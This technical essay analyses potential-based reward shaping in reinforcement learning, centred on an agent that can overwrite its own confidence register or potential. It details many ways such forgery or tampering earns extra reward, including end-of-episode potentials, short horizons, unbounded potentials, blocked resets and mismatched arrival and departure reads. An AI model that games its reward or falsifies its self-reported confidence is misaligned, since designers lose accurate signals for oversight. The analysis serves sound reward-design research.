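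These step-by-step charges can mislead readers of a training log. Overwriting the register and leaving it alone are worth almost the same to an agent that discounts at 0.9, but the undiscounted totals over 100 steps are −9.2 for the agent that overwrites it and −2.0 for the agent that doesn't (derived here). Those totals make it look as if shaping punishes the forgery. The same effect appears in the navigation tasks of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, where potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Without discounting, an agent that stayed at its starting distance for all 324 steps allowed would collect 3.24 in holding income, while a successful run of 20 steps collects about 0.1.

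The balance also requires the agent to discount future rewards by the same γ that the designers used in the bonus. If the bonus uses γ = 0.9, an agent that discounts at 0.8 gains 0.4 by overwriting the register, while one that discounts at 0.95 loses 0.8 (derived here).

Inflating the register would increase the agent's reward under other kinds of bonus. If the bonus at each step equaled the register's value, the agent would collect a discounted total of 10 by holding the register at 1.0, compared with 2 by leaving it at 0.2. If the designers rewarded only increases, the agent could raise and lower the register indefinitely, collecting 0.8 every second step for a discounted total of about 4.2 (derived here). The agent that rode a bicycle in circles collected repeated bonuses in the same way, but this agent can do so without moving.

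### Why an edit still counts as history

The register example can be checked by hand, but the same reasoning applies to any memory, however complicated. Theorem 4.2 of Lidayan and colleagues guarantees that shaping preserves the best learning algorithms if the potential is a fixed function of the history. The theorem doesn't seem to cover an agent that overwrites the confidence stored in its register, because the agent's evidence no longer determines that value.

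However, the history in the theorem includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, and overwriting the register is an action. The history is a complete record of the run, whether or not anyone stores it. If an agent deletes its internal log file, the deletion becomes one more event in the history. Lidayan and colleagues note that learning algorithms usually keep only a lossy memory of what has happened, but that the full history still contains everything their internal state depends on.

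To make the argument precise, let mₜ be the contents of memory at step t. Suppose a fixed rule U produces the next contents from the current ones, the agent's action and whatever the agent then observes:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, aₜ, rₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁).

The action aₜ may be an ordinary move, an edit to the memory, or both. Starting from m₀ and applying U once for each step gives the memory as a function of the history, mₜ = M(hₜ). The potential is then

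Φ(mₜ) = Φ(M(hₜ)) = Ψ(hₜ).

Since Φ and M are both fixed, Ψ is a fixed potential over histories, and Theorem 4.2 applies to it (derived here). The argument holds whether or not the memory is true. For example, M may assign a confidence of 1.0 both to a history containing a thousand careful readings and to one containing a single forgery.

The history must include the agent's edits. Okudo and Yamada used the list of visited states as the history, which would show that the agent had overwritten a register only if the register were part of the state. The history must also record the results of any edits that depend on chance, and any changes someone else makes to the register.

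Even an agent that rewrites the code of Φ can gain nothing by it. Here the code counts as part of the memory, and the machine that runs it counts as the fixed rule. If the pipe robot makes its potential return 100 everywhere, it gains 0.9 × 100 + 1 = 91 at once, then loses 10 per step, which totals 90 after discounting. It ends up with 1, the same as if it had done nothing (derived here). The gain cancels only if the new code supplies both the arrival value and the departure value at every later step, and if the agent cannot keep raising the number without limit.

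Researchers have modelled agents that edit their own memory in much this way, though without using the memory as a potential. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, an agent receives memory bits with each observation and has extra actions that change them. With enough bits, it can behave optimally in a world it sees only in part, even though it chooses each action from its current inputs alone. In *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses two actions at every step, one on the world and one on its memory.

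### A language model that writes its own potential

In *Learning What to Remember*, Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) trained a language model with a potential that depends on memory the model writes. This model, the writer, reads a long document in chunks and, after each chunk, replaces its short note with a new one. A second language model, the reader, uses the note to extract facts from the document. The reader never changes during training, and its answers are scored against known correct ones.

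The real reward for a rewrite is the reader's score on the current chunk. A good note may also help with much later chunks, and the potential is meant to give the writer credit for this immediately. It is the total score the reader would get on all the remaining chunks if it kept using the existing note. The credit for a rewrite is the real reward, plus the potential of the new note over the chunks still to come, minus the potential of the old note. There is no discounting, and the potential after the last chunk is zero.

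Suppose the writer adds a line that would raise the reader's score by 0.5 on each of the next two chunks. The writer immediately receives an extra 1.0 in credit. If it deletes the line at the next rewrite, before either chunk has benefited, it loses the whole 1.0 (derived here). The writer gains from the line only if it keeps it until the reader uses it, and that gain comes from the real reward. Tang and colleagues prove that the credit for the rest of a document always equals the remaining real reward minus the potential of the note before the current rewrite. The writer can no longer change that earlier note, so the potential does not affect which rewrite is best.

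The potential did affect how well the writer learned. Tang and colleagues compared their method with training on the real rewards alone, which has the same objective. On both extraction tasks they tried, only the version with the potential consistently did better than a reader with no notes. It also cut the average note from 202 tokens (pieces of words) before training to 43. They note that their proof covers the average direction of the training updates, and that the rescaling they use in practice makes the actual updates differ from it.

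This is a working example of a fixed potential over editable memory, but the experiment did not test for tampering. The reader's score is used for both the real reward and the potential. If the writer found a phrase that falsely raised the score and kept it in the note, the real reward would rise too, and the cancellation would not prevent that.

### Which task the guarantee covers

The composition argument gives a guarantee about the agent and its memory taken together. Designers usually want to know about the original task, whose states describe the maze or the pipe and leave out the agent's memory. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Fouad Bahrpeyma warns against treating the two as the same. The review separates five things that a potential may depend on (most of the examples here are illustrations):

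| What the potential depends on | Example | What one can claim |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule set in advance | A potential that shrinks by 1 percent at each step | Invariance, once the state includes the time |
| A summary whose next value depends only on the present situation | A correctly updated belief, or a count of visits | Invariance over the state and the summary together |
| The learner's internals | Value estimates, stored experience or the current policy | At most, invariance over a process that includes those internals |
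| The whole history, with no shorter summary | The exact order in which a robot entered every room | Invariance over histories |
| Information that arrives later | An arrival value recomputed after further training, beside an old departure value | No guarantee from the theorem |

A single register with a known update rule fits the second row fairly well, because the position and the register together determine what can happen next. A potential computed from a neural network's value estimates belongs in the third row, the case Bahrpeyma is most sceptical about. The enlarged state would have to contain everything in the learner that the potential depends on. It would be enormous, different for every learner, and constantly changing. Someone would also have to show that it follows fixed rules, as the standard theory requires. Even then, invariance over the enlarged process would not imply that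 the original task keeps its optimal policies.

In the original task, the state is just the agent's position. In the shaped problem, an agent that stays in the same cell may earn 0.7 while it overwrites the register and −0.1 on the next step. No reward function defined on positions alone can describe both rewards, so the shaped problem is not an MDP over the original states. Results about such MDPs therefore do not automatically apply to it.

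The potential can also depend on the policy itself. Suppose it is higher for policies that choose their actions more decisively. Two policies could then start from the same position with potentials of 0.9 and 0.5. The leftover −d₀ would differ between them, so the less decisive policy would get a shaped return 0.4 higher for the same real return (derived here).

Training also often evaluates a policy one episode at a time, while the agent's memory carries over between episodes. The shaping rewards can then cancel out over a whole lifetime without cancelling out within each episode. This is why Lidayan and colleagues have a weaker theorem for ordinary reinforcement learning. It requires a bounded potential that never falls during training, and guarantees only that the best policy under the shaped reward will eventually be close to optimal. An agent that can lower its register as well as raise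 it does not meet that condition.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make the kind of claim that Bahrpeyma questions in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. Their language model breaks a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one, and they use this score as the potential. They enlarge the state to include the current subgoal as well as the agent's situation. They argue that every optimal policy of the enlarged problem gives an optimal policy of the original, however wrong the scores are.

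This held in a test on a three-state task, where the agent earns 1 by moving forward twice and loses 0.1 whenever it stays back. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 0.90 without shaping. The same policy was best under all four sets of potentials tested, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward, though its shaped value ranged from −5.05 to 1.40.

The result agrees with the 1999 theorem, but the check is small and the agent in it could not alter the potentials. The check also leaves a potential on the final state. For a constant potential of 1, the reported value is 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 comes from the final state's potential and could have changed the ranking in another task. The general proof has a larger gap. When the agent completes a subgoal, the shaping term evaluates the state's potential under the old subgoal on arrival and under the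 new one on departure. These two values can differ, so the potentials need not cancel, contrary to the proof (derived here).

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for shaping to preserve the optimal policies of the original task, even when the potential depends on arbitrary variables, including everything that happened in earlier episodes. In an episode that ends at step N, shaping changes the return from step t onwards by γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ. Shaping preserves the optimal policies if, at every step t, the expected value of this change does not depend on the action taken at that step.

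This answers part of Bahrpeyma's objection, because a potential that depends on the learner's internals can be safe for the original task if it passes this test. But it may fail if the agent can edit its memory, because the final potential Φ_N will then normally depend on the agent's edits unless the designers fix it in advance. Forbes and colleagues also note that many exploration bonuses change so much during training that a learner cannot be expected to settle on value estimates that ignore time.

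The identity itself still holds despite the objection. It concerns single runs, so it needs no assumption about which variables form the state or which of them the agent can see. Shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even among policies that cannot see the register, if the agent starts with the same register whatever its policy, arrival and departure values match, and the end term vanishes (derived here).

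*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* applies the same reasoning to agents that see only the few grid squares in front of them, while the potential comes from a map they cannot see. Because of the time limit there, shaping can slightly change the difference between two policies' returns. At γ = 0.99 and 324 steps, the change is at most about 8 percent of the largest potential.

None of this ensures that the agent will find the best policy. In one of the paper's experiments, where agents had a view of 5 × 5 squares, some agents trained with a potential based on the shortest path got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Adding a constant to the potential turned the reward for standing still into a penalty, but some agents still got stuck.

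### Indifference and deterrence

When the potentials cancel, shaping leaves the agent indifferent to inflating its own potential, because later deductions for keeping the register high offset the reward for raising it. Shaping therefore doesn't deter the edit, and the agent has a reason to avoid it only if making it reduces the real reward.

Inflating the potential can lower the agent's return by delaying a real reward. Suppose the agent is two steps away from a real reward of 10, and overwriting the register takes one step. With γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 if the agent goes straight for it, but 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 if it overwrites the register first. The delay therefore reduces the reward's discounted value by 0.81. The loss would be the same without shaping.

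How much time an edit takes depends on how the memory works. In one version of *Learning Policies with External Memory*, each memory action changes a single bit, so an agent that had to change three bits would delay its reward by three steps and lose about 2.2. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' design, the agent acts on its memory and the world in the same step, so the edit would take no time (both derived here).

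The agent may also lose real reward by making worse decisions. Suppose the pipe robot gets a reward of 10 for correctly deciding whether to close a valve and nothing otherwise. Its sensor is right 80 percent of the time, and a reading takes one step. Taking a reading before deciding gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. If the robot instead spends that step making itself certain that there is a leak, it decides no better than chance, and its expected reward is 4.5, which is 2.7 lower (derived here).

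That loss arises because the robot acts on the belief it has corrupted. Suppose instead that it makes decisions using an accurate belief and keeps a separate confidence figure that affects only the potential. If it can edit the figure while it takes the reading, it still expects 7.2. A designer who separates the belief from the confidence figure, perhaps to make the system easier to inspect, also removes the robot's reason to keep the figure accurate.

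The same is true wherever a belief does not matter to the task. The robot may already have made its decision, or the belief may concern a pipe it will never have to repair. If the edit also loses the robot no reward, nothing deters it. The theorem preserves the whole set of optimal policies, which then includes some that falsify the register and some that leave it alone. Which one the agent follows may depend on how its software breaks ties or on behavior left over from training. Even a very small real advantage, such as saving a little battery power by skipping an update, would be enough to decide which.

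The designers may still care a great deal about a false confidence figure, which could be dangerous if they also use the figure to decide when the robot can work without supervision. The robot has no reason to avoid that harm unless the real reward includes it.

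## Starting values, endings and horizons

The agent with the confidence register gained nothing by forging it. In that example, though, the run never ended, the agent could not choose the register's starting value, the register had a ceiling, and the bonus used the agent's own discount factor. Many training set-ups lack at least one of these features, and the agent can then gain by forging. Suppose the same register starts at 0.2, γ = 0.9, and the agent can overwrite the register with 1.0.

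### Runs that end

Suppose, as before, that the run stops after five steps with the last potential left in place. The forgery then gains 0.9⁵ × 0.8 = 0.47, because it raises the boundary term γ⁵Φ(s₅) by that amount (derived here).

The agent may have to give up some real reward to get this gain of 0.47. Suppose the discount factor on a goal is 0.81 if the agent goes straight there and 0.729 if it stops to edit the register first. The delay loses 0.081 for each point the goal is worth, so forging first gives a higher return if the goal is worth less than about 5.8. However, the boundary term depends only on what the register holds at the end. If the agent has a step to spare after reaching the goal, it can collect the real reward first and forge the register on the last step, gaining the full 0.47 however valuable the goal is (derived here).

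*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a potential left over at the end of an episode can lead an agent to choose the wrong final state, even without tampering. In the paper's example, one final state gives a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. An agent that can write to its own potential could create the same problem in any final state it chose.

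Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that shaping normally subtracts each potential on the next step, but no step follows the last one, so the last potential must already be zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

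With this rule, the five-step task gives the following bonuses (derived here):

| What the agent does | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the register at 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Overwrites it on step 1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Overwrites it on step 4 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

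Overwriting the register on step 5 changes nothing, because the arrival value on that step is zero whatever the register holds. This is true only if the training code supplies the zero. If the designers rely on the agent's software to clear the register at shutdown, an agent that forges the register and blocks the clearing gains 0.9⁵ × 1.0 = 0.59 over one that does neither (derived here).

Two similar rules do not work as well. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the whole bonus on the last step to zero, but he found that this only moves the problem back one step. The potential after step 4 would then be left over, and forging it would gain 0.9⁴ × 0.8 = 0.52, slightly more than before (derived here). The other rule gives every final state the same nonzero potential, which Grześ shows is safe without discounting. With discounting, a final potential of 1 adds 0.81 to the agent's return if it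 stops after two steps and 0.59 if it stops after five, so this rewards ending the run early, whether by finishing the task or by failing at it (derived here).

### Time limits and side effects

Grześ treats a run that hits a time limit as having ended, so its last potential should also be zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* sets the potential to zero only when the agent reaches the goal or falls into lava, not when time runs out. With the paper's 324-step limit and γ = 0.99, the agent would gain only about 0.03 by forging the register (derived here).

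Some learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the rewards the agent would have collected afterwards. If the estimate is accurate, it includes the later bonuses, which sum to minus the last potential, so the gain from forging disappears (derived here). An algorithm that has not yet learned to subtract the register's potential from its estimate would miss this correction.

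The zero rule can also make early training more dangerous. In the earlier lava example, the potential was negative, so the jump to zero gave the agent a larger immediate bonus for dying than for moving forward.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* measured deaths in lava during the first 500,000 training steps. Among agents that saw 7 × 7 squares, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9 percent with a potential based on the shortest path, and 53.3 percent with one based on straight-line distance. The rise fits the paper's prediction about the terminal rule. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the two potentials also differed in whether they steered the agent around the lava.

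Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves nonzero potentials on final states because they can speed up learning more. This may be a reasonable trade when the potentials come from a fixed map, but if the agent can edit them, it rewards the agent for doing so.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

An agent with a short planning horizon treats the task as though it ended at that horizon. Lidayan and colleagues limit how much harm this can do in their Lemma A.1. They consider an algorithm that maximises its shaped return over the first k steps. Compared with the best algorithm for the real reward over the same k steps, it loses at most

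2γᵏφ_max,

where φ_max is the largest absolute value the potential can take.

Shaping changes the return over k steps by γᵏφ(h_k) − φ(h₀). The starting potential φ(h₀) is the same for every algorithm, so only γᵏφ(h_k) can favor one algorithm over another. This term lies between −γᵏφ_max and +γᵏφ_max, so the advantage is at most 2γᵏφ_max. If an algorithm has a higher return than another with shaping, its real return can therefore be lower by at most 2γᵏφ_max.

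For the register, φ_max is 1, so the bound is 1.18 for an agent that plans five steps ahead and 0.01 for one that plans 50 ahead. The incentive to forge is smaller than the bound, 0.47 at five steps, because the register can only rise from 0.2 to 1.0 (derived here).

Corollary A.2 extends the bound to the real reward over the whole run:

2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)),

where R_max is the largest absolute value of a single real reward. The added term covers what the agent may lose by ignoring everything after step k. If real rewards are at most 1, the bound at k = 5 is 11.8, and 10.6 of this would remain without any shaping (derived here). Most of the possible loss comes from planning too few steps ahead.

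When the agent can tamper, φ_max has to be the largest value it could write, even if honest values are much smaller. If the agent could set the register as high as 100, the Lemma A.1 bound at five steps would be 118. A longer horizon offsets this fairly quickly, because γᵏ shrinks geometrically. The bound falls below 0.01 after 51 steps if the register's maximum is 1, and after 94 steps if it is 100 (derived here).

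An agent can also face this incentive in a task that never ends. Suppose it plans five steps ahead and replans after every step. Each plan leaves out the deductions that fall beyond its fifth step, so overwriting the register appears to be worth 0.47. The agent will overwrite it even though its bonus over the whole run will be −0.2 (derived here).

### Memory that carries over between episodes

The zero rule makes each episode's bonuses add up to minus the potential at its start. This is harmless if every episode starts from the same memory. But if the memory carries over, an agent can influence the start of the next episode through what it leaves in the register at the end of this one.

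In a long series of five-step episodes, with discounting that continues from one to the next, an agent that leaves the register at 0.2 loses 0.2 at the start of every episode, for a discounted total of −0.49. If it erases the register during the first episode, it loses 0.2 only once, for a total of −0.2. If it raises the register to 1.0 and keeps it there, its total is −1.64 (derived here). An agent that plans across episodes would therefore gain by understating its confidence.

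The same penalty applies to an agent that becomes confident honestly, so the bonus gives it a reason to forget what it has learned. It might not have to lose the knowledge, because it could copy its confidence figure to another file, set the register to zero before the episode ends, and restore the figure at the start of the next one. Restoring it would earn an immediate bonus of 0.9 (derived here).

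*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the method that lets potentials depend on earlier episodes. The original version adjusts the last potential of every episode to cancel all the bonuses before it. Lidayan and colleagues argue that this is unsuitable for potentials that measure the value of information, because what an agent observes in one episode can still be useful in the next.

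They do use the zero rule in their own bandit experiment, where the agent's life ends after ten pulls and its knowledge really does become useless. For longer-lived memory, the alternative is to leave the last potential in place and carry it into the next episode. The potentials then cancel across the boundary, as they would in the middle of a run. But an agent that considers only the current episode gets credit for the last potential and never sees the later deduction. The choice of rule therefore determines which kind of agent has a reason to tamper (derived here):

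| How far the agent looks | Last potential set to zero | Last potential carried over |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of the current episode | Gains nothing | Gains 0.47 by raising the register to 1.0 |
| Across all episodes | Gains 0.29 by erasing the register | Gains nothing |

Designers can avoid both incentives by measuring the potential relative to its value at the start of the episode. If the register starts an episode at 0.7, the training code records that figure, subtracts 0.7 from every potential in the episode, and sets the final potential to zero. The bonuses in each episode then add up to zero, whatever the register held at the start or end (derived here). The code has to keep the recorded figure where the agent cannot change it.

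This does not answer Lidayan and colleagues' objection, because the agent still loses any reward it earned for learning when each episode ends. A learner that considers one episode at a time would get no lasting credit for information that becomes useful only later. Such credit is valuable for exploration, but it requires a potential that carries over between episodes, and an agent that can falsely raise that potential can earn the credit too.

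### Potentials without a ceiling

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that even in a run that never ends, the boundary term γᵀΦ(s_T) is certain to vanish only if the potential is bounded. This condition prevents an agent from profiting by raising its potential indefinitely.

Suppose the register has no maximum and the agent doubles it at every step. After T steps, the boundary term is

0.9ᵀ × 0.2 × 2ᵀ = 0.2 × 1.8ᵀ,

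which is about 71 after 10 steps and continues to grow. Each bonus is 0.9 times twice the old value, minus the old value, so the agent receives 0.16, then 0.32, then 0.64, and never has a negative step (derived here). It is like a borrower who repays every loan with a larger one. The deductions all arrive on time, but the next increase always more than covers them.

An unbounded potential keeps the boundary term from vanishing only if it grows by a factor of at least 1/γ per step, or about 11 percent growth at γ = 0.9 and 1 percent at γ = 0.99 (derived here). If the agent just adds 1 to the register at each step, discounting eventually outpaces the growth and the term still goes to zero.

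Some measures of confidence could grow that fast under tampering. For example, designers might use the precision of the agent's estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance, as the potential. Precision doubles every time the agent halves its reported variance, and an agent that can edit the variance could halve it at every step. The pipe robot's entropy potential cannot grow this way, because uncertainty about a yes-or-no question always lies between 0 and 1 bit.

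A computer's number format also imposes a maximum, but it is usually much too high to help. Standard double-precision numbers reach about 10³⁰⁸, so a register that started at 0.2 could double more than a thousand times before it overflowed (derived here). Designers need to set a much lower limit and enforce it after the last point where the agent could interfere.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, a reward model observes a robot and estimates how far each movement has advanced the task, as a fraction between −1 and 1. A positive fraction closes that share of the remaining distance to completion, and a negative one removes that share of the progress so far. Progress that starts at 0 therefore always stays between 0 and 1. Even if the model wrongly gave the largest possible estimate at every step, the potential would reach 1 and stop there.

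### Leaving out the discount

Designers sometimes reward the plain change in potential,

F = Φ(next) − Φ(current),

although the agent discounts future rewards. The potential Φₜ then enters the return twice. The agent receives it on arrival, with a weight of γᵗ⁻¹, and pays it on departure one step later, with the smaller weight γᵗ. The difference, (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φₜ, is left over at every step. In a run without end and with a bounded potential, the bonuses therefore add up to

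−Φ₀ + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φₜ,

where the sum starts at t = 1. *Robo-Dopamine* derives the same formula in an appendix.

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ add up to 1, so the second term is a weighted average of all later potentials, with the earliest counting most. The agent can raise this average by reaching a high potential quickly and staying there. Overwriting the register with 1.0 makes the average 1.0 and the total 0.8, whereas leaving it alone keeps the average at 0.2 and the total at zero. The agent receives the 0.8 gain on the first step, and later steps don't subtract it (derived here).

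*Robo-Dopamine* calls this incentive a "semantic trap", since it draws a robot towards states where the task looks nearly finished. Suppose a robot has reached a progress of 0.9, and its only reward is the change in progress. A final movement would either complete the task, raising progress to 1, or ruin it, lowering progress to 0 permanently. The robot would gain 0.1 or lose 0.9, so it will attempt the movement only if it expects a better than 90 percent chance of success. If the discount is restored and completion earns a separate reward, the bonuses from that point add up to −0.9 whatever the robot does, so it has a reason to try even if success is unlikely (derived here).

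The researchers tested the effect on a subset of three real-world tasks. The full method succeeded in 85.0 percent of trials. Without the policy-invariant form of shaping, success fell to 41.3 percent, and the robots tended to stop in states that were good enough but incomplete. They reached those states by moving the objects, not by tampering with the progress estimate. But the formula uses only the estimate's value, so a robot that could falsify the estimate would have the same incentive to do so and then stop.

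To let the robots train without a human judge, this system also gives the completion reward when estimated progress reaches 0.95. A falsely high estimate could therefore earn the completion reward as well as the shaping bonus. Even if restoring the discount cancelled the bonus, the robot would still gain the completion reward.

Bonuses for information gain usually leave out the discount too, so they do not cancel for an agent that discounts future rewards. If the pipe robot overwrites its entropy figure with zero, it earns 1 bit at once and keeps it, while one genuine reading earns about 0.28 bits on average. Further readings could never raise the total above 1 bit, and their bonuses would come later (derived here). An agent that cares only about the bonus therefore does better by forging the figure.

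An agent that does not discount can safely use the plain difference in a run that ends, provided the designers set the last potential to zero. Otherwise, forging the register would gain 0.8 however long the run lasted, because without discounting, the last potential would not shrink. Tang and colleagues' document-reading model was safe in this respect because its potential was zero after the last chunk.

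### Potentials that can only rise

Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for ordinary training, Theorem 4.3, which covers bounded potentials that never fall and that carry over from one episode to the next. For any small amount ε, there is a training step after which, if the algorithm produces a policy that maximises the shaped return, that policy's real return is within ε of the best possible.

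The proof relies on the potential running out of room to rise. Over an episode of N steps that starts at training step t, the shaped return is

real return − φ(hₜ) + γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ).

The starting potential is the same for every policy, so only the last term can favour one policy over another. The potential is bounded and never falls, so it approaches a limit, and from some point on it rises by less than ε in total. After that point, any advantage the last term gives the chosen policy is less than ε.

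A register that starts at 0.2 and stops at 1.0 can rise by only 0.8 in total over training, so it can rise by 0.1 or more at most eight times, whether through learning or forgery. In five-step episodes, an agent that forges the register up to 1.0 gains 0.47 in that episode and cannot do so again (derived here).

The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length, because a potential left over after two steps is worth more than one left over after five. When an episode ends early, Lidayan and colleagues add the bonuses the agent would have received if it had waited until the normal end with its history unchanged. In the register example, this reduces the leftover after two steps from 0.81 to 0.59, which equals the leftover after five.

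### Levers and a mountain car

Lidayan and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a task with 100 levers, where one lever gives a reward of 10 and the rest give nothing. Their potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, which can rise to 100 and never falls. They trained DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, with γ = 0.9 and 32 random seeds per condition.

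After the agent has tried 50 levers, a new one gives a bonus of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1, and an old one gives −5. Both bonuses are negative, but the new lever's is 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives −10, so the bonus no longer affects the choice (derived here, before any rescaling). On average, the agents tried more levers with this bonus than without one, and they still settled on the lever that gave a reward.

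A second bonus rewarded variety in the last 10 pulls. Variety falls whenever the agent repeats itself, so the bonus never runs out. With this bonus, the agents kept switching between the lever that gave reward and others that did not.

The other experiment used Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The car must first drive up the opposite slope to build up speed. It loses one point per step, and an episode lasts 200 steps unless the car reaches the goal sooner. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps, with 10 seeds for each of three bonuses:

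- A bonus for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley helped it climb higher early on. But the agents eventually avoided the goal so that they could keep collecting the bonus.
- The same distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but did not help learning. The researchers suggest that the car received negative bonuses as it rolled back down, which it has to do to gain speed.
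- The greatest distance reached so far in training, used as a potential, does not fall when the car rolls back. It helped the agents explore further and reach the goal sooner, without leading them to avoid it.

The training code calculated the third potential from a running record, M. When the car went further than M, M moved halfway towards the new distance. Otherwise it stayed the same. M carried over from one episode to the next. The agents could raise M only by driving, so the experiment shows that the bonus resists exploitation through ordinary behaviour, but it does not test tampering.

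### What forgery and resets do to the guarantee

The argument that M is bounded would fail if the agent could write to M. The valley's finite width limits the distance that can be recorded without tampering, but not the value an agent could write. The training code would have to cap M directly.

With a cap, the theorem limits how much an agent can gain by forging the record, but a forgery can still make the record useless. If M is at its maximum, driving further cannot raise it, so the agent gets no more encouragement to explore. Because the record never falls, one successful forgery can have this effect for the rest of training (derived here).

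The theorem also doesn't specify when the guarantee begins. A potential might stay at 0.2 for a million steps because the agent has not discovered that it can edit the register. The potential may look settled, but it can still rise by 0.8, and it will jump if the agent finds the edit. There is a step after which no more large rises occur, but designers can identify it only in hindsight (derived here).

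Resetting the record is a more direct way around the theorem. Suppose the agent raises the register to 1.0 on the last step of each episode, and a script restores it to 0.2 before the next one begins. The agent is rewarded for the increase each time, so it receives 0.39 per five-step episode, compared with −0.08 if it leaves the register alone. Under the theorem, the agent could gain the extra 0.47 only once, but with the reset it can do so in every episode (derived here). A crash that loses the stored file would have the same effect, as would an agent that deletes the file after the training code has calculated its last bonus.

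These resets would be harmless if the last potential were set to zero, because each episode would start at 0.2 and its bonuses would add up to −0.2. They cause trouble only when the designers leave the last potential in place and rely on the record never falling. Designers may also reset the record themselves. Lidayan and colleagues suggest a potential based on how accurately the agent's model predicts a fixed set of events. They recommend replacing the set from time to time so that learning does not stall, but keeping each set for enough episodes for the potential to settle. If the agent can falsify the accuracy figure, each replacement that lowers the figure gives it another chance to gain extra reward.

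## Changing the potential between arrival and departure

An agent can also gain in the middle of a run, without touching the first potential or the last. The earlier identity for any run was

total bonus = −d₀ + Σ γᵗ(cₜ − dₜ) + γᵀc_T.

The middle sum adds the differences between cₜ, the potential credited when the agent arrives in a state, and dₜ, the potential subtracted when it leaves that state. If the training code credits 1.0 on arrival and subtracts 0.4 on departure, the agent keeps 0.6, discounted by γᵗ, and no later step cancels it.

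This can happen even if Φ never changes. Suppose the code reads the confidence register at the end of each step for the arrival value and again at the start of the next step for the departure value. The register starts at 0.2 and γ = 0.9, as before. An agent that can write to the register between readings can set it to 1.0 for every arrival and to 0 for every departure after the first. It then earns 0.7 on the first step and 0.9 on every later step, for a discounted total of 8.8, compared with −0.2 if it leaves the register alone (derived here). Forging the register gained nothing in the earlier example because a single reading served as both the arrival value and the next departure value.

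The two numbers can also differ because the rule Φ has changed in the meantime. This is common, since many systems revise their potentials during training.

### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed how to let a potential change without losing the guarantee. They add the time to the shaping term:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Here Φₜ is the potential function in use when the agent arrived at s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when it arrives at s′. On the next step, the code subtracts Φₜ₊₁(s′), the same value it just credited. Every cₜ therefore equals its dₜ, so the middle sum is zero and the shaped return is again the real return minus the first potential.

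This sum is the same whatever causes the potential to change, whether new data, a correction from a person, a random number generator or the agent's own interference.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 100 at the goal. In one condition, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the agent's distance from the goal, which encouraged it to move away. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in both conditions, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

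The test shows that a potential can keep changing without harming the final policy, but it could not show whether the departure value must be the stored one. If the code had drawn a new random number for each departure, the arrival and departure values would still have been equal on average, because the agent could neither predict nor influence the draws (derived here). The agent can gain reward from a mismatch when it can predict or influence them.

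In a second test, two agents earned 10 if they coordinated, lost 10 if they tried and failed, and earned 5 if they took a safe option. One set of random potentials gave the failure state a potential between 35 and 50 and every other state at most 15. The agents still never settled on failure. But with several agents, the guarantee is only that shaping preserves the set of equilibria, the outcomes where no agent would gain by changing its behavior alone. Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, and in this test it led them to coordinate more often.

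Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to a set of initial value estimates. Initial estimates cannot account for later changes in the potential.

### What the guarantee requires

Later papers often cite the 2012 result in a single sentence. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) summarises it as an extension to time-dependent potentials that also guarantees policy invariance. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites it as the reason the paper's potential can keep improving throughout training without biasing the agent towards worse policies. These summaries are accurate but leave out two conditions.

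One condition is that a state's potential must have the same value when the agent leaves the state as when it arrived. Devlin and Kudenko say informally that the code must use each state's potential from the time when the agent visited it. A programmer who calls the potential function twice at every step, once for the state the agent left and once for the state it entered, breaks this condition as soon as the function changes.

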